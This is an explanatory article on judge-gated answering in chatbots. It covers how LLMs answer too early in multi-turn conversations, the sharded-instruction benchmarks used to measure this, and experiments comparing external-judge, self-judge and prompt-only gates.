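# Judge-gated answering in dialogue systems

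## What goes wrong when a chatbot answers too early?

In judge-gated answering, a separate step checks at every turn of a conversation whether the user has said enough for the chatbot to propose an answer. The *assistant* is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text. It talks to the user and writes the answers. The *judge* is a model or classifier that reads the conversation so far and returns a yes or a no. The *gate* is the rule that the assistant attempts an answer only when the judge returns a yes. The judge can be a different model from the assistant (an *external judge*) or the assistant's own model, run a second time with a judging prompt (a *self-judge*).

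A conversation reaches *sufficiency* when it contains everything a correct answer requires. An *answer attempt* is a reply that proposes a complete answer, and it is a *premature answer* if it comes before sufficiency. A *deferral* is a reply that withholds an answer, with or without a clarifying question. Without a judge, chatbots often answer prematurely and rarely defer, which is the problem judge-gated answering targets.

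### Underspecified requests

A request is underspecified when it leaves out details that the right answer depends on. For example, a user might ask a database assistant to find the large stores without explaining that size means the number of products, or that "large" means above the average. The user may give those details in later messages or never give them.

People leave details out by default. In 1949 the linguist George Zipf described a "principle of least effort", by which speakers use no more words than they think they need. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey a complete question through a chat window, and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason: many users begin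 with vague or even inconsistent goals and work out what they want as the exchange goes on.

A human helper would usually ask for a missing detail. Laban and colleagues cite research on conversation logs that found people about 15 times more likely than LLMs to ask a follow-up question. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Developers reward models for being helpful, and training on human feedback often penalizes evasive replies, so a model fills in a missing detail with what a typical user would probably mean. They see the early answer as a rational strategy, not simply a mistake. That view is reasonable, since users often do want a provisional answer at once. But the early answer causes problems when the guess is wrong and the conversation has to continue from it.

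### Splitting a task into shards

Most benchmarks give the model the full instruction in one message, so they cannot detect this problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban's team built a test that detects it by splitting existing benchmark tasks into pieces. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and several later studies reuse its tasks.

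Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, the first version of the paper, illustrate the method with a word problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and Jay wants 60. How long will that take? Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and the answer is five hours. The split version delivers the same content in five *shards*, one per user message:

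1. How long until Jay is ready?
2. The snowballs are for a fight with Jay's sister.
3. Jay makes 20 an hour.
4. The target is 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

An assistant that answers after the fourth message will divide 60 by 20 and report three hours, which is wrong even though the division is correct. The second shard, however, doesn't affect the result, so a conversation can contain enough information for a correct answer before it includes every shard.

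Making the shards takes four steps. First, an LLM marks the separate pieces of information in the original instruction, and the researchers discard any instruction with fewer than three. The LLM then rewrites each piece so that it stands on its own, putting the overall goal first and the rest in any order. Next, the researchers test each instruction with ten attempts at the original, ten at the shards joined into one message, and ten at the joined shards in shuffled order. They keep an instruction only if both joined versions score at least 80% of the original's score. Finally, they read and edit every remaining instruction by hand.

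Each task then runs in three settings. In the *full* setting, the assistant receives the original instruction in one message. In the *concatenated* setting, it receives all the shards at once, as a bulleted list. In the *sharded* setting, it receives at most one shard per turn. The concatenated setting is a control. If a model does well on the list but badly on the same shards spread over turns, lost information or awkward rewording cannot explain the difference.

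### The simulated user, the reply classifier and the scoring rule

A second LLM, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the shards, picks the one that best fits the conversation so far, and rephrases it lightly. If the assistant asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user can reveal the fifth shard next. The assistant isn't told that information will arrive in pieces, because the experiment is meant to show its default behavior.

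After each reply, another GPT-4o-mini prompt sorts the assistant's text into one of seven types. The examples below apply them to the snowball problem.

| Reply type | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer attempt | Proposes a complete answer | "It will take three hours." |
| Clarification | Asks one brief question | "How many does Jay need?" |
| Interrogation | Asks several questions | "How many, how fast, and do any melt?" |
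| Discussion | Talks the problem through without answering, asking or refusing | "We divide the target by the net rate." |
| Hedging | Gives several answers under different assumptions | "Three hours if none melt, longer if some do." |
| Refusal | Declines, with no question | "There is not enough information." |
| Missing | Returns nothing | (blank) |

The system scores only answer attempts. Another component extracts the number, query or code from the attempt, and a task-specific program checks it. When the researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand, the classifier was right about 95% of the time and the extraction 97%. Errors that disadvantaged the assistant appeared in fewer than 2% of conversations.

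On tasks with a right or wrong answer, a conversation counts as a success as soon as any attempt is correct, and as a failure if the shards run out first. With N shards the assistant may get N tries, compared with one in the full setting, and a lucky guess on the second turn earns full credit. A wrong early attempt can therefore lower the score only through its effect on later replies. The assistant also fails if it is still asking questions after the last shard, because it gets no further turn.

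### How far scores fell

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models from eight developers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving math problems, captioning tables, and summarizing sets of documents. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions, and they ran each model on each instruction ten times per setting, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

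Every model did worse on every task in the sharded setting than in the full one. The average loss was 39% of the full-setting score. The concatenated setting kept 95.1% of the full-setting score, so the rewording accounts for only a small part of the loss. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 93.0 on database queries in the full setting, 86.5 with the shards in a list, and 46.0 with the shards spread over turns. The two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as far as the others.

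The ten repetitions allowed the researchers to separate two kinds of loss. For each instruction they took the mean score, the 90th percentile, which they call *aptitude*, and the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which they call *unreliability*:

- P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N
- A = 90th percentile of the scores
- U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model solves nine problems out of ten on every run, for a mean score of 90. Its mean could fall to 60 because it can now solve only six of the problems, which is a loss of aptitude, or because it still solves all nine but each on only six or seven runs out of ten, which is a loss of reliability. The observed drop was mostly a loss of reliability. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a good run and a bad one on the same instruction averaged about 50 points. The models could still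 solve most of the problems, but whether they did depended heavily on the path the conversation took, which a system designer can try to control.

Splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to produce the effect. In a smaller experiment on 31 instructions that were more complex, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points when each instruction came in one message to 49 points when the same content came in two. Repeating the user's earlier messages at each turn recovered only part of the loss.

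These numbers may be too low or too high for real users. Laban and colleagues consider them an underestimate because their simulated user always supplies every detail eventually and never gives up or wanders off. Liu and colleagues stress a bias in the other direction, which is that the simulated user rarely objects when the assistant assumes something false, whereas a real person who reads "three hours" may well reply that snowballs melt. Both effects are plausible, and simulation alone cannot show which is larger.

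### Models of 2026

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still lose accuracy. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward on the same six tasks. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. The clearest gains were in Python, where some models lost only 10 to 20%. Liu and colleagues used the four tasks that have a right or wrong answer and put the shards in a fixed, logical order. GPT-5.2's score still fell from 92.7 to 48.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 94.7 to 60.8.

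*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent results, from eight models on 414 tasks from the same benchmark. Mean accuracy was 91.7% with the task in one message and 55.4% with the task spread over turns, a relative loss of about 40%. However, the average includes some small, older models, and the scoring is stricter because only the final reply counts, so lucky early guesses get no credit. Scores for two of the newer models show how uneven the progress is.

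| Accuracy (%), one message → over turns | Python code | Math | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

The gap has nearly closed for GPT-5.6-Luna in code, and Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may explain why. In database queries and tool calls, both models lose close to half their accuracy or more, much as the 2025 models did.

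*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) describes a harder test, in which simulated users reveal details, revise them and switch to related requests, making six changes per conversation. GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on grade-school math, but only from 86% to 80% on repairing real software. These figures measure more than premature answering, since a model must also discard what the user has withdrawn.

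### The timing of the first attempt

One conversation in the original study shows how an early guess can affect later answers. The user asked Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without giving any details. The model invented four kinds of pastry, including chocolate croissants, and added up their calories. Over the next five turns, the user mentioned 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins and gave the figures needed to calculate their calories. The model kept revising its entries for the invented croissants alongside the real items. Its final answer was 45,000 calories, which covers only the muffins. The correct total was 85,000.

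On several tasks, models' last attempts in sharded conversations were also 20 to 300% longer than their answers when the same tasks were given in one message, apparently because the models built on earlier drafts instead of discarding them.

Laban and colleagues tested whether early attempts generally go with worse results by grouping conversations by how far along they were when the assistant first attempted an answer. They could do this only for code and math, because on the other four tasks the models usually attempted an answer on the first turn.

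| First answer attempt, as a share of the conversation's turns | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 30.9 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 41.4 | 56.2 | 65.6 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5 | 43.1 | 53.5 | 66.4 | 50.2 |

On average, the score more than doubles from the earliest group to the latest. All 15 models did better in the last group than in the first, though some, such as DeepSeek-R1 in the final column, did not improve at every step. Assistants that answered early could try again on every later turn with the same information that late answerers had, and the scoring rule would have credited any success. Having more information therefore doesn't fully explain why late attempts scored higher.

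This is still a correlation. The researchers did not choose when the models answered, and the problems a model answers early may differ from those it answers late. The grouping could also exaggerate the trend. A correct attempt ends the conversation, so if the shares count only the turns that took place, a successful first attempt always falls into the last group, however few shards the user had revealed.

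Even so, the table is a reason to try making the model wait. A gate that blocks every attempt until the user has given enough information to answer would necessarily delay the first attempt. The delay would raise scores only to the extent that early answers cause the later errors, and only if the judge can tell when the user has said enough.

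## How does a judge-gated pipeline work, turn by turn?

A judge-gated system runs the same short loop each time the user sends a message. In the pseudocode below, H is the conversation history, J is the judge, A is the assistant writing an answer, and D is the step that writes a deferral.

```
H = empty
for each turn t = 1, 2, 3, ...
    add the user's message u(t) to H
    v(t) = J(H)            # YES or NO
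    if v(t) = YES:
        r(t) = A(H)        # the assistant may attempt an answer
    else:
        r(t) = D(H)        # the assistant defers
    send r(t) to the user
    add r(t) to H
```

The judge runs before the assistant writes anything, so when it returns a no, there is no draft answer. Each verdict applies to only one turn. When the next message arrives, the judge runs again on the longer history, even if it has already returned a yes. After a yes, the assistant may answer or reply with a question. J, A and D can be three different programs or one model under three prompts.

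### The external judge and the self-judge

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) tested one gate of each kind as baselines for its own training method. The assistants were five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, working on the math problems from the sharded benchmark.

In GATED-EXTERNAL, the judge is GPT-4o-mini, whichever model is the assistant. In GATED-SELF, the assistant's own model makes a second pass over the conversation with a judging prompt. An external judge can be stronger than the assistant, but the operator has to run or pay for another model. A self-judge avoids that, but it probably shares the assistant's weaknesses. For example, a small model that overlooks a missing quantity when it answers may overlook it again when it judges.

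After the judge answers yes, both designs run the assistant with the benchmark's default prompt. For math, this prompt is one sentence telling the model it will be solving math problems. It doesn't mention that information is arriving in pieces or that a judge has approved an attempt. Neither gate consistently improved accuracy over having no gate.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec don't print the judge's prompt, but they describe it as a short rubric that asks whether the conversation contains enough information to attempt a final answer and requires a YES or NO. The exact wording matters because a model can attempt an answer to almost anything, so asking whether it can attempt one sets a lower standard than asking whether every necessary value is present. They also don't specify what the assistant sends after a NO, or whether its deferrals stay in the history. Anyone who repeats the experiment has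 to fill in these details, and the choices could change the results.

*Deep Research API with the Agents SDK* (Alwell and Jain, 2025), which presents example code for OpenAI's research agents, includes a complete judging prompt. The prompt instructs a first model to "decide whether clarifications are required". If they are, the first model passes the request to a model that asks questions, and otherwise to a model that writes a research brief. A yes from this judge means defer, the reverse of the convention in *Found in Conversation*, so a builder who swaps one judge for another has to check what a yes means. The prompt gives no test for when a clarification is required, so the model has to set its own standard.

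OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes a similar setup in ChatGPT, where one model clarifies the user's request and rewrites it in more detail before a different model does the research. The developer version skips the clarifying and rewriting, so its research model starts work on whatever it receives. Unlike the gates in *Found in Conversation*, which run at every turn of a conversation, ChatGPT's check happens before one long job.

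### Deciding and answering in one pass

A builder can also ask the assistant to judge and reply in a single pass. Chen, Wu and Leskovec tested two such designs and published both prompts in full.

PROMPT-RULE adds four rules to the assistant's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The assistant must not invent values. It must not compute a final answer until the user has stated every quantity the calculation needs. While any are missing, it must list them. Once it has them all, it must answer immediately without asking for confirmation. The last rule is meant to keep the assistant from deferring too often, which the other three could encourage.

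PROMPT-SELFCHECK requires every reply to begin with READY: YES or READY: NO. After a NO, the assistant may say only that information is missing. After a YES, it must show its work and finish with a number. The test scores only replies that begin with YES, so an answer given after a NO gets no credit.

| Design | Model that decides | Separate judging call? | What holds back an early answer |
|---|---|---|---|
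| GATED-EXTERNAL | GPT-4o-mini | Yes | The program doesn't request an answer |
| GATED-SELF | The assistant's own model | Yes | The program doesn't request an answer |
| PROMPT-RULE | The assistant's own model | No | The instruction alone |
| PROMPT-SELFCHECK | The assistant's own model | No | The instruction, plus a label that software can check |

One-pass designs are simpler and use one fewer call, but they rely on the assistant to follow the instruction while also producing a helpful answer. In PROMPT-SELFCHECK the label comes first, so a model that doesn't reason before replying has to choose the label before working through the problem.

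Unlike the gated designs, both one-pass designs also include a hint at the start of the prompt that the user will provide information gradually over several messages. Laban and colleagues left that hint out of the original benchmark because a real assistant wouldn't have it. Comparing the one-pass and gated designs therefore tests the effect of the hint as well as the number of passes.

### What the judge reads

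The judge needs whatever background the task depends on. For example, it can't determine whether a request for "large stores" is complete without a description of what the database records about each store. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) simulates a medical consultation in which a system questions a patient before answering a multiple-choice question. Its judge reads the question and its options, the patient's first description, and a log of every follow-up question and reply. The judge in NVIDIA's *Clarifier Agent*, which runs before an automated research job, can read summaries of files the user has uploaded and search the web before deciding whether to ask anything.

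It is less clear whether the judge should also read the assistant's earlier replies. The judge needs them to interpret a user's "yes" or "both", which answers a question the assistant asked, but it may mistake an assumption in them for a fact. If the assistant has already written "assuming no snowballs melt", the judge could treat the question of melting as settled.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested the effect of removing the assistant's replies. Their judge is a small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations instead of answering a prompt. They trained one version on single questions and then applied it to conversations. For Granite 4.1 8B, removing the replies raised the classifier's score for distinguishing between sufficient and insufficient conversations from 0.789 to 0.829, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This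 is a small gain for one model and an unusual kind of judge, so it doesn't settle whether to remove replies for judges that work from a prompt.

### A verdict or a score

A judge can return a plain yes or no, or a score that the program compares with a threshold. A score lets the builder make the gate stricter or looser without rewriting the prompt. Kamiński and colleagues convert their classifier's output into a probability that something is missing, and the assistant asks a question when the probability is at least 0.5. On recorded scores for Qwen3.5-9B, raising that threshold to 0.8 would cut the share of conversations in which the assistant still asks a question after the final turn, when it has enough information to answer, from 19.1% to 1.9%. It would also let through more premature answers on earlier turns.

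Li and colleagues compared three formats for the judge's verdict, which were a yes or no, a number from 0 to 1, and a five-point confidence scale. The three performed about equally well when the judge gave only a verdict, and all three improved when it also had to write down its reasons. Running the judge several times and combining its verdicts lowered accuracy unless it also wrote down its reasons.

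The written reasons seem to have helped mainly by improving the questions. In one case, the judge noted that the patient hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease. The step that wrote the next question could read this note, and it asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. Accuracy fell when the judge's output was hidden from that step. These detailed comparisons used GPT-3.5, so the differences between formats may not carry over to current models. It is still plausible that a judge should report any gap it identifies instead of just answering no.

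### What the assistant does after a no

The simplest deferral is a fixed statement that more information is needed. It can't contain a premature answer, because no model generates it, but it doesn't help the user decide what to say next.

The assistant can instead ask for a specific detail. Kamiński and colleagues add a fixed instruction to the user's message, telling the assistant to ask one question about the most important missing fact. NVIDIA's judge returns its verdict and the question to ask together. Alwell and Jain have a separate model ask two or three questions at once, which saves turns but gives the user more to answer each time.

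Asking for a detail only works if the model can guess what is missing. Kamiński and colleagues found that 62% to 77% of gated conversations, depending on the model, included at least one question that the user's remaining information couldn't answer. Instructing the model to ask also doesn't prevent it from answering. For one model, almost a third of the premature answers came on turns when the gate had called for a question. A program could catch these answers by classifying each reply before sending it.

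The best form of deferral may change as the conversation goes on. For their training method, Chen, Wu and Leskovec prepared example deferrals that are general in the early turns, when the model has little basis to know what is missing, and more specific later. GPT-4o-mini checked that each requested detail was missing and necessary. The published description includes no such check in the gates themselves.

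A builder also has to decide how many clarifying questions the system may ask. NVIDIA sets a default limit of three, after which the research begins even if the judge still rates the conversation insufficient. A limit protects the user from endless questions, but the system may then proceed without enough information.

### Which replies stay in the history

The pseudocode adds every reply to H, as an ordinary chatbot does. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is a good default. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply in real conversations using different versions of the history, and GPT-5 compared the results.

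Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often matched or beat keeping the full text. Keeping the user's messages but replacing the assistant's with a placeholder lowered quality modestly. Deleting the whole history lowered it much more.

Huang and colleagues explain the results partly by "context pollution", in which a model carries errors from its earlier replies into later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code for UMAP, a method of mapping complex data onto a simple plot, and later asked to use t-SNE, a different method. When the model could see its old reply, it copied a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when the old reply was removed.

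A gate reduces this risk because a blocked answer never enters the history. Deferrals contain fewer assumptions than answers, so there is less reason to remove them from the history, although several in a row could lead the model to keep deferring. If a deferral contains a question, removing it leaves the user's short reply without the context needed to understand it.

Rewriting the exchange as plain statements avoids that problem. In a version of MediQ without a separate judge, Li and colleagues removed repeated questions and turned the rest of the log into a paragraph about the patient, and GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Similarly, the research model in the pipeline from OpenAI's guide receives a rewritten request that includes the user's clarifications.

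### The snowball problem with a gate

The snowball problem from the previous section shows where a gate can help and where it has difficulty. The table uses verdicts from an *oracle gate*, an experimental gate that is always right about when the conversation becomes sufficient.

| Turn | New information | What the assistant could calculate | Oracle's verdict | Assistant's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
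| 1 | The user wants to know how long until Jay is ready | Nothing | No | Asks what Jay has to prepare |
| 2 | Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with a sister | Nothing | No | Asks how fast Jay makes snowballs |
| 3 | Jay makes 20 an hour | Nothing, without a target | No | Asks how many Jay needs |
| 4 | Jay needs 60 | 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours | No | Asks whether anything else affects the total |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 60 ÷ (20 − 8) = 5 hours | Yes | Answers five hours |

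The first three turns are easy to judge because a necessary number is visibly missing, so a competent judge should block an answer. After the fourth message, the problem looks complete. A careful person who read only those four messages would also say three hours, and that would be correct if the user had nothing to add. The oracle blocks the answer only because it has information about the fifth message.

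A real judge would therefore probably return a yes at turn 4. The assistant would report three hours, the user would mention the melting, and the judge would return another yes. The assistant would have to correct its calculation with its own wrong answer in the history, which is what the gate is supposed to prevent. A stricter judge could return a no at turn 4 and have the assistant ask "anything else?" That would avoid the mistake, but it would also add a turn to every problem that is already complete. A limit on questions can fail at the same point. With NVIDIA's default of three, the system would ask a question after each of the first three messages and answer after the fourth.

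Whether turn 4 counts as sufficient depends on what the user says in the last message. If the user said that no snowballs melt, that would only confirm what most people would assume, and three hours would already have been right. Kamiński and colleagues had this problem when they labeled their benchmark. Their rule marks a conversation as insufficient until the user has revealed every item on a predefined list of necessary facts. When they checked the lists, they found many facts that merely confirmed a default, so they used another model to remove them. They also discarded 81 conversations that they couldn't label reliably, which left 423.

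The order of the messages also matters. A good question can get the user to mention the melting earlier. If the user mentions the sister last, the conversation is sufficient after four messages, and a judge that waits for the fifth defers excessively.

Kamiński and colleagues traced one of their simulated conversations, which has the same structure. Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much money she raises. Qwen3.5-9B was the assistant. After the user gave the number of trays, the gate estimated a 0.995 probability that something was missing, and the assistant asked how many muffins each tray held. After the user replied, the probability fell to 0.793, and the assistant asked about the price.

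After the user gave the price, the probability fell to 0.345, below the threshold. The gate opened, and the assistant multiplied 72 muffins by $2 to get $144. Then the user mentioned the donation. The probability rose to 0.403 but stayed below the threshold, and the assistant corrected its answer to $108.

The gate let through a wrong answer, $144, at the third turn and a correct answer at the fourth. It blocks answers that score above a threshold, and the correct answer scored higher than the wrong one, so any threshold low enough to block the $144 answer would also have blocked the correct one.

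## What happened when external and self-judging gates were tested?

*Found in Conversation* provides the most direct comparison of the two designs, and both gates lowered accuracy on most models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec ran five openly available models on the 103 grade-school math problems in the sharded benchmark. Each model attempted every problem ten times under each condition, so each score in the table summarizes 1,030 conversations. The simulated user, reply classifier and scoring rule came from the original benchmark.

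### Accuracy with and without a gate

The last row of the table shows how well each model did without a gate when it received all the shards in one message. These scores are a rough upper limit on what a remedy could recover.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-13B | Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39.2 | 44.7 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| External judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 28.5 | 36.8 | 45.6 | 37.9 | 42.5 |
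| Self-judge | 30.7 | 4.4 | 37.7 | 30.0 | 63.0 |
| PROMPT-SELFCHECK | 27.2 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 56.1 | 68.2 |
| PROMPT-RULE | 29.4 | 31.3 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| All shards in one message | 60.2 | 71.5 | 85.0 | 82.2 | 89.4 |

The external judge lowered accuracy on all five models, by 7.9 points (Llama-3.1-8B) to 18.7 points (Phi-4). The self-judge lowered it on four, by 8.5 to 40.3 points. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than one problem in 20 when it judged its own conversations.

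Only Phi-4 gained from a gate, and the gain was just 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for its ungated score runs from 54.6 to 67.8, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

The external judge did better on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen and OLMo, and the self-judge did better on Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4. The average loss was 13.4 points with the external judge and 18.5 with the self-judge, but Llama-3.1-8B accounts for that difference. Without it, the average loss is 14.8 points with the external judge and 13.1 with the self-judge.

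The losses are probably real, because every model's score with the external judge falls below the confidence interval of its ungated score. The same is true of the self-judge's four losses. But Chen, Wu and Leskovec give no intervals for the gated runs and don't compare the gated and ungated runs problem by problem, which would be a more precise test. The least certain loss is that of Llama-3.1-8B with the external judge, where the score of 36.8 is just under the interval's lower limit of 38.3.

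The two prompt-only designs did better than the gates on the larger models. PROMPT-RULE, which tells the assistant not to calculate until it has every quantity, raised OLMo's accuracy by 6.9 points and Phi-4's by 6.7. PROMPT-SELFCHECK, which makes the assistant begin each reply by declaring whether it is ready, raised them by 1.7 and 7.0 points. Both prompts lowered accuracy on the other three models. On Qwen, OLMo and Phi-4, each prompt beat both gates. Only the prompts included a hint that information would arrive gradually, so the comparison doesn't establish that one pass is better than two.

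### How the scoring rule affects a gate

The benchmark's rule that one correct attempt is enough favors an assistant that keeps trying. The ungated conversations averaged a little over five turns, often enough for several attempts, and a gate prevents some of those attempts. Most early attempts are wrong, but some succeed because the missing shard doesn't affect the result or because the assistant's assumption happens to be true.

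The next table gives the scores for four hypothetical five-turn conversations under the benchmark's rule (middle column) and a common alternative (right-hand column).

| What the assistant does | Any correct attempt counts | Only the last reply counts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers wrongly four times, then correctly | 100 | 100 |
| Waits until turn 5, then answers correctly | 100 | 100 |
| Guesses correctly on turn 3, but would be wrong by turn 5 | 100 | 0 |
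| Waits until turn 5, then asks "anything else?" | 0 | 0 |

Under both rules, an assistant that gives four wrong answers before a right one scores as well as one that waits. Preventing the wrong answers has some value, because a real user might have acted on one of them, but neither rule includes that benefit in the score.

The last row is the most damaging for a gate. A real user could reply "no, that's all" and get the answer on the next turn, but the simulated user has no next turn, so a single no from the gate at the end makes a solvable problem count as a failure.

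A short calculation shows how few of these mistakes a gate can afford. Suppose that a gate blocks every early attempt and that, after a yes, the assistant is as accurate as it is with all the shards in one message. If *c* is that accuracy and *y* is the share of complete conversations that the judge approves, then:

- gated score = *y* × *c*

For Phi-4, *c* is 89.4. To match the ungated score of 61.2, the judge would have to approve 68% of complete conversations (61.2 / 89.4). For the other models, the share is between 63% and 69%. A judge that wrongly blocked much more than a third of complete conversations would therefore make even this ideal assistant score lower than it does without a gate.

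Assistants sometimes fail to answer at the end even without a gate. Chen, Wu and Leskovec counted the conversations in which the ungated assistant made no attempt after receiving every shard, all of which count as failures. The second row below shows these conversations as a share of all failures.

| Ungated conversations (%) | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-13B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
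| No attempt after the last shard | 17.7 | 22.2 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Share of all failures | 29 | 40 | 12 | 27 | 34 |

Some of these conversations may also contain a wrong answer from an earlier turn. Even so, excessive deferral was already a substantial problem for four of the five models, and a gate cannot directly fix it. A gate can stop the assistant from answering, but when it allows an answer, the assistant can still ask another question instead.

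Gated systems are also more exposed to errors in the scoring software. Laban and colleagues inspected conversations by hand and found cases in which the software failed to extract an answer on one turn but succeeded on a later one. An assistant with a single attempt has no later answer to score. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, found the usual rule for matching final answers inadequate on these math problems and added a language model to check correctness. If the usual rule misses some correct answers, it probably lowers the score of a gated assistant more than that of one that can repeat its answer.

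The effect of the scoring rule varies by task. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well models support people in crisis, normally grades only the last reply. When criteria could be met in any turn, an additional 13.5% of them counted as met. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), which tests models that read images, records when the correct answer first appears, whether it ever appears, and whether the last reply still gives it, so it doesn't have to choose one rule. Keeping the same records for gated conversations would show how many points came from lucky early attempts.

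A system that waits can still score well under this rule. After training with the method *Found in Conversation* proposes, the same five models scored between 60.4 and 82.4 under the same rule and failed to answer at the end in only 0.9 to 3.3% of conversations. The benchmark penalizes a system that is still waiting at the end, and the gates may have often made that mistake.

### Where the lost points went

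Chen, Wu and Leskovec report only the final scores, not how often each judge returned yes or no at each turn. After a yes, the assistant runs as it would without a gate, so a judge that always returned yes would reproduce the ungated system. Premature approvals alone therefore can't explain why the scores fell below the ungated ones, and the noes must have caused the losses, apart from random variation.

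A "no" from the gate could lower the score in several ways. On the last turn, it fails a conversation that was ready for an answer. On an earlier turn, it may block an attempt that would have been correct. It also leaves a deferral in the history, which could make the assistant more hesitant later or change which shard the simulated user reveals next.

We can't separate these effects using the scores alone. For example, with the external judge, every model scored between 46% and 54% of what it scored with all the shards in one message. The judge may have approved about half of the complete conversations, and the assistant then answered as well as it did with a single message. Or the judge may have approved nearly all of them, but the assistant answered about half as well. A less strict judge would help in the first case, but improving the judge would make little difference in the second.

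An experiment by Kamiński and colleagues makes it plausible that the external judge in *Found in Conversation* caused losses by blocking answers at the wrong times. Alongside their classifier gate, they tested a gate that made the assistant ask a clarifying question equally often but at random turns. Compared with no gate, the random gate lowered success by 6 to 25 points on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The losses in *Found in Conversation* fall within the same range, although the tasks and models differ.

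Llama-3.1-8B's drop from 44.7% to 4.4% probably has a narrower cause. The model must have blocked its own answers in most of the conversations it would otherwise have solved. Yet it scored 39.9% under PROMPT-SELFCHECK, which gives credit only when the reply begins by declaring the assistant ready, so it could recognize many solvable conversations when prompted differently.

This points to a problem with the judging prompt, or with how the program read the verdict, rather than a complete inability to judge. For instance, a program that accepts only a bare YES would treat a longer reply as a no, even one that concluded the information was sufficient. Chen, Wu and Leskovec don't specify how they handled verdicts in the wrong format and describe only one judging rubric. The hint that information would arrive gradually may also have helped under PROMPT-SELFCHECK.

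Their own, more general explanation is that the results are consistent with earlier findings that it is hard to overturn a model's ingrained behavior with prompts. That fits the smaller models' results with the prompt-only designs, where the instruction has to override the habit of answering at once. It fits the gates less well, because the external gate doesn't require the assistant to change its habits. And if the judge shared the habit of treating incomplete requests as complete, it would approve too many conversations, which would leave the score close to the ungated one instead of well below it.

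The paper also concludes that methods applied without training are insufficient for this problem, but its results show only that two particular prompts and two particular gates fell well short. Chen, Wu and Leskovec cite research showing that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's performance considerably, and the same could be true of a judge's prompt.

### The limits of the experiment, and later tests

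The five assistants are small models from 2024, and the only external judge, GPT-4o-mini, is an inexpensive model from the same year. It is also prone to the problem it was supposed to prevent. When Laban and colleagues tested it as an assistant on the same math problems, it scored 88.0 with the shards in one message and 58.7 when they were spread over turns.

On that test, Phi-4 scored 90.4 with the shards in one message, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini, so the external gate did not give Phi-4 a judge that was better at math. The judge's skill at math doesn't explain the other results either. Llama-3.2-3B did slightly worse with GPT-4o-mini as its judge than when it judged itself, even though GPT-4o-mini is much better at these problems.

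The gated scores are meaningful only when compared with ungated scores from the same experiment, because ungated scores vary between studies. Laban and colleagues measured 37.4, 46.3 and 52.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo and Phi-4 on the sharded math problems, between 7 and 9 points below the ungated scores in *Found in Conversation*. That gap is about as large as the external judge's effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

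Chen, Wu and Leskovec tested the gates only on math. On database queries and tool calls, models usually attempt an answer on the first turn, so a gate would have more premature answers to block and might help more. But the simulated user kept supplying details even if a deferral didn't indicate what to say next. Real users might not, so the gates could do worse with them.

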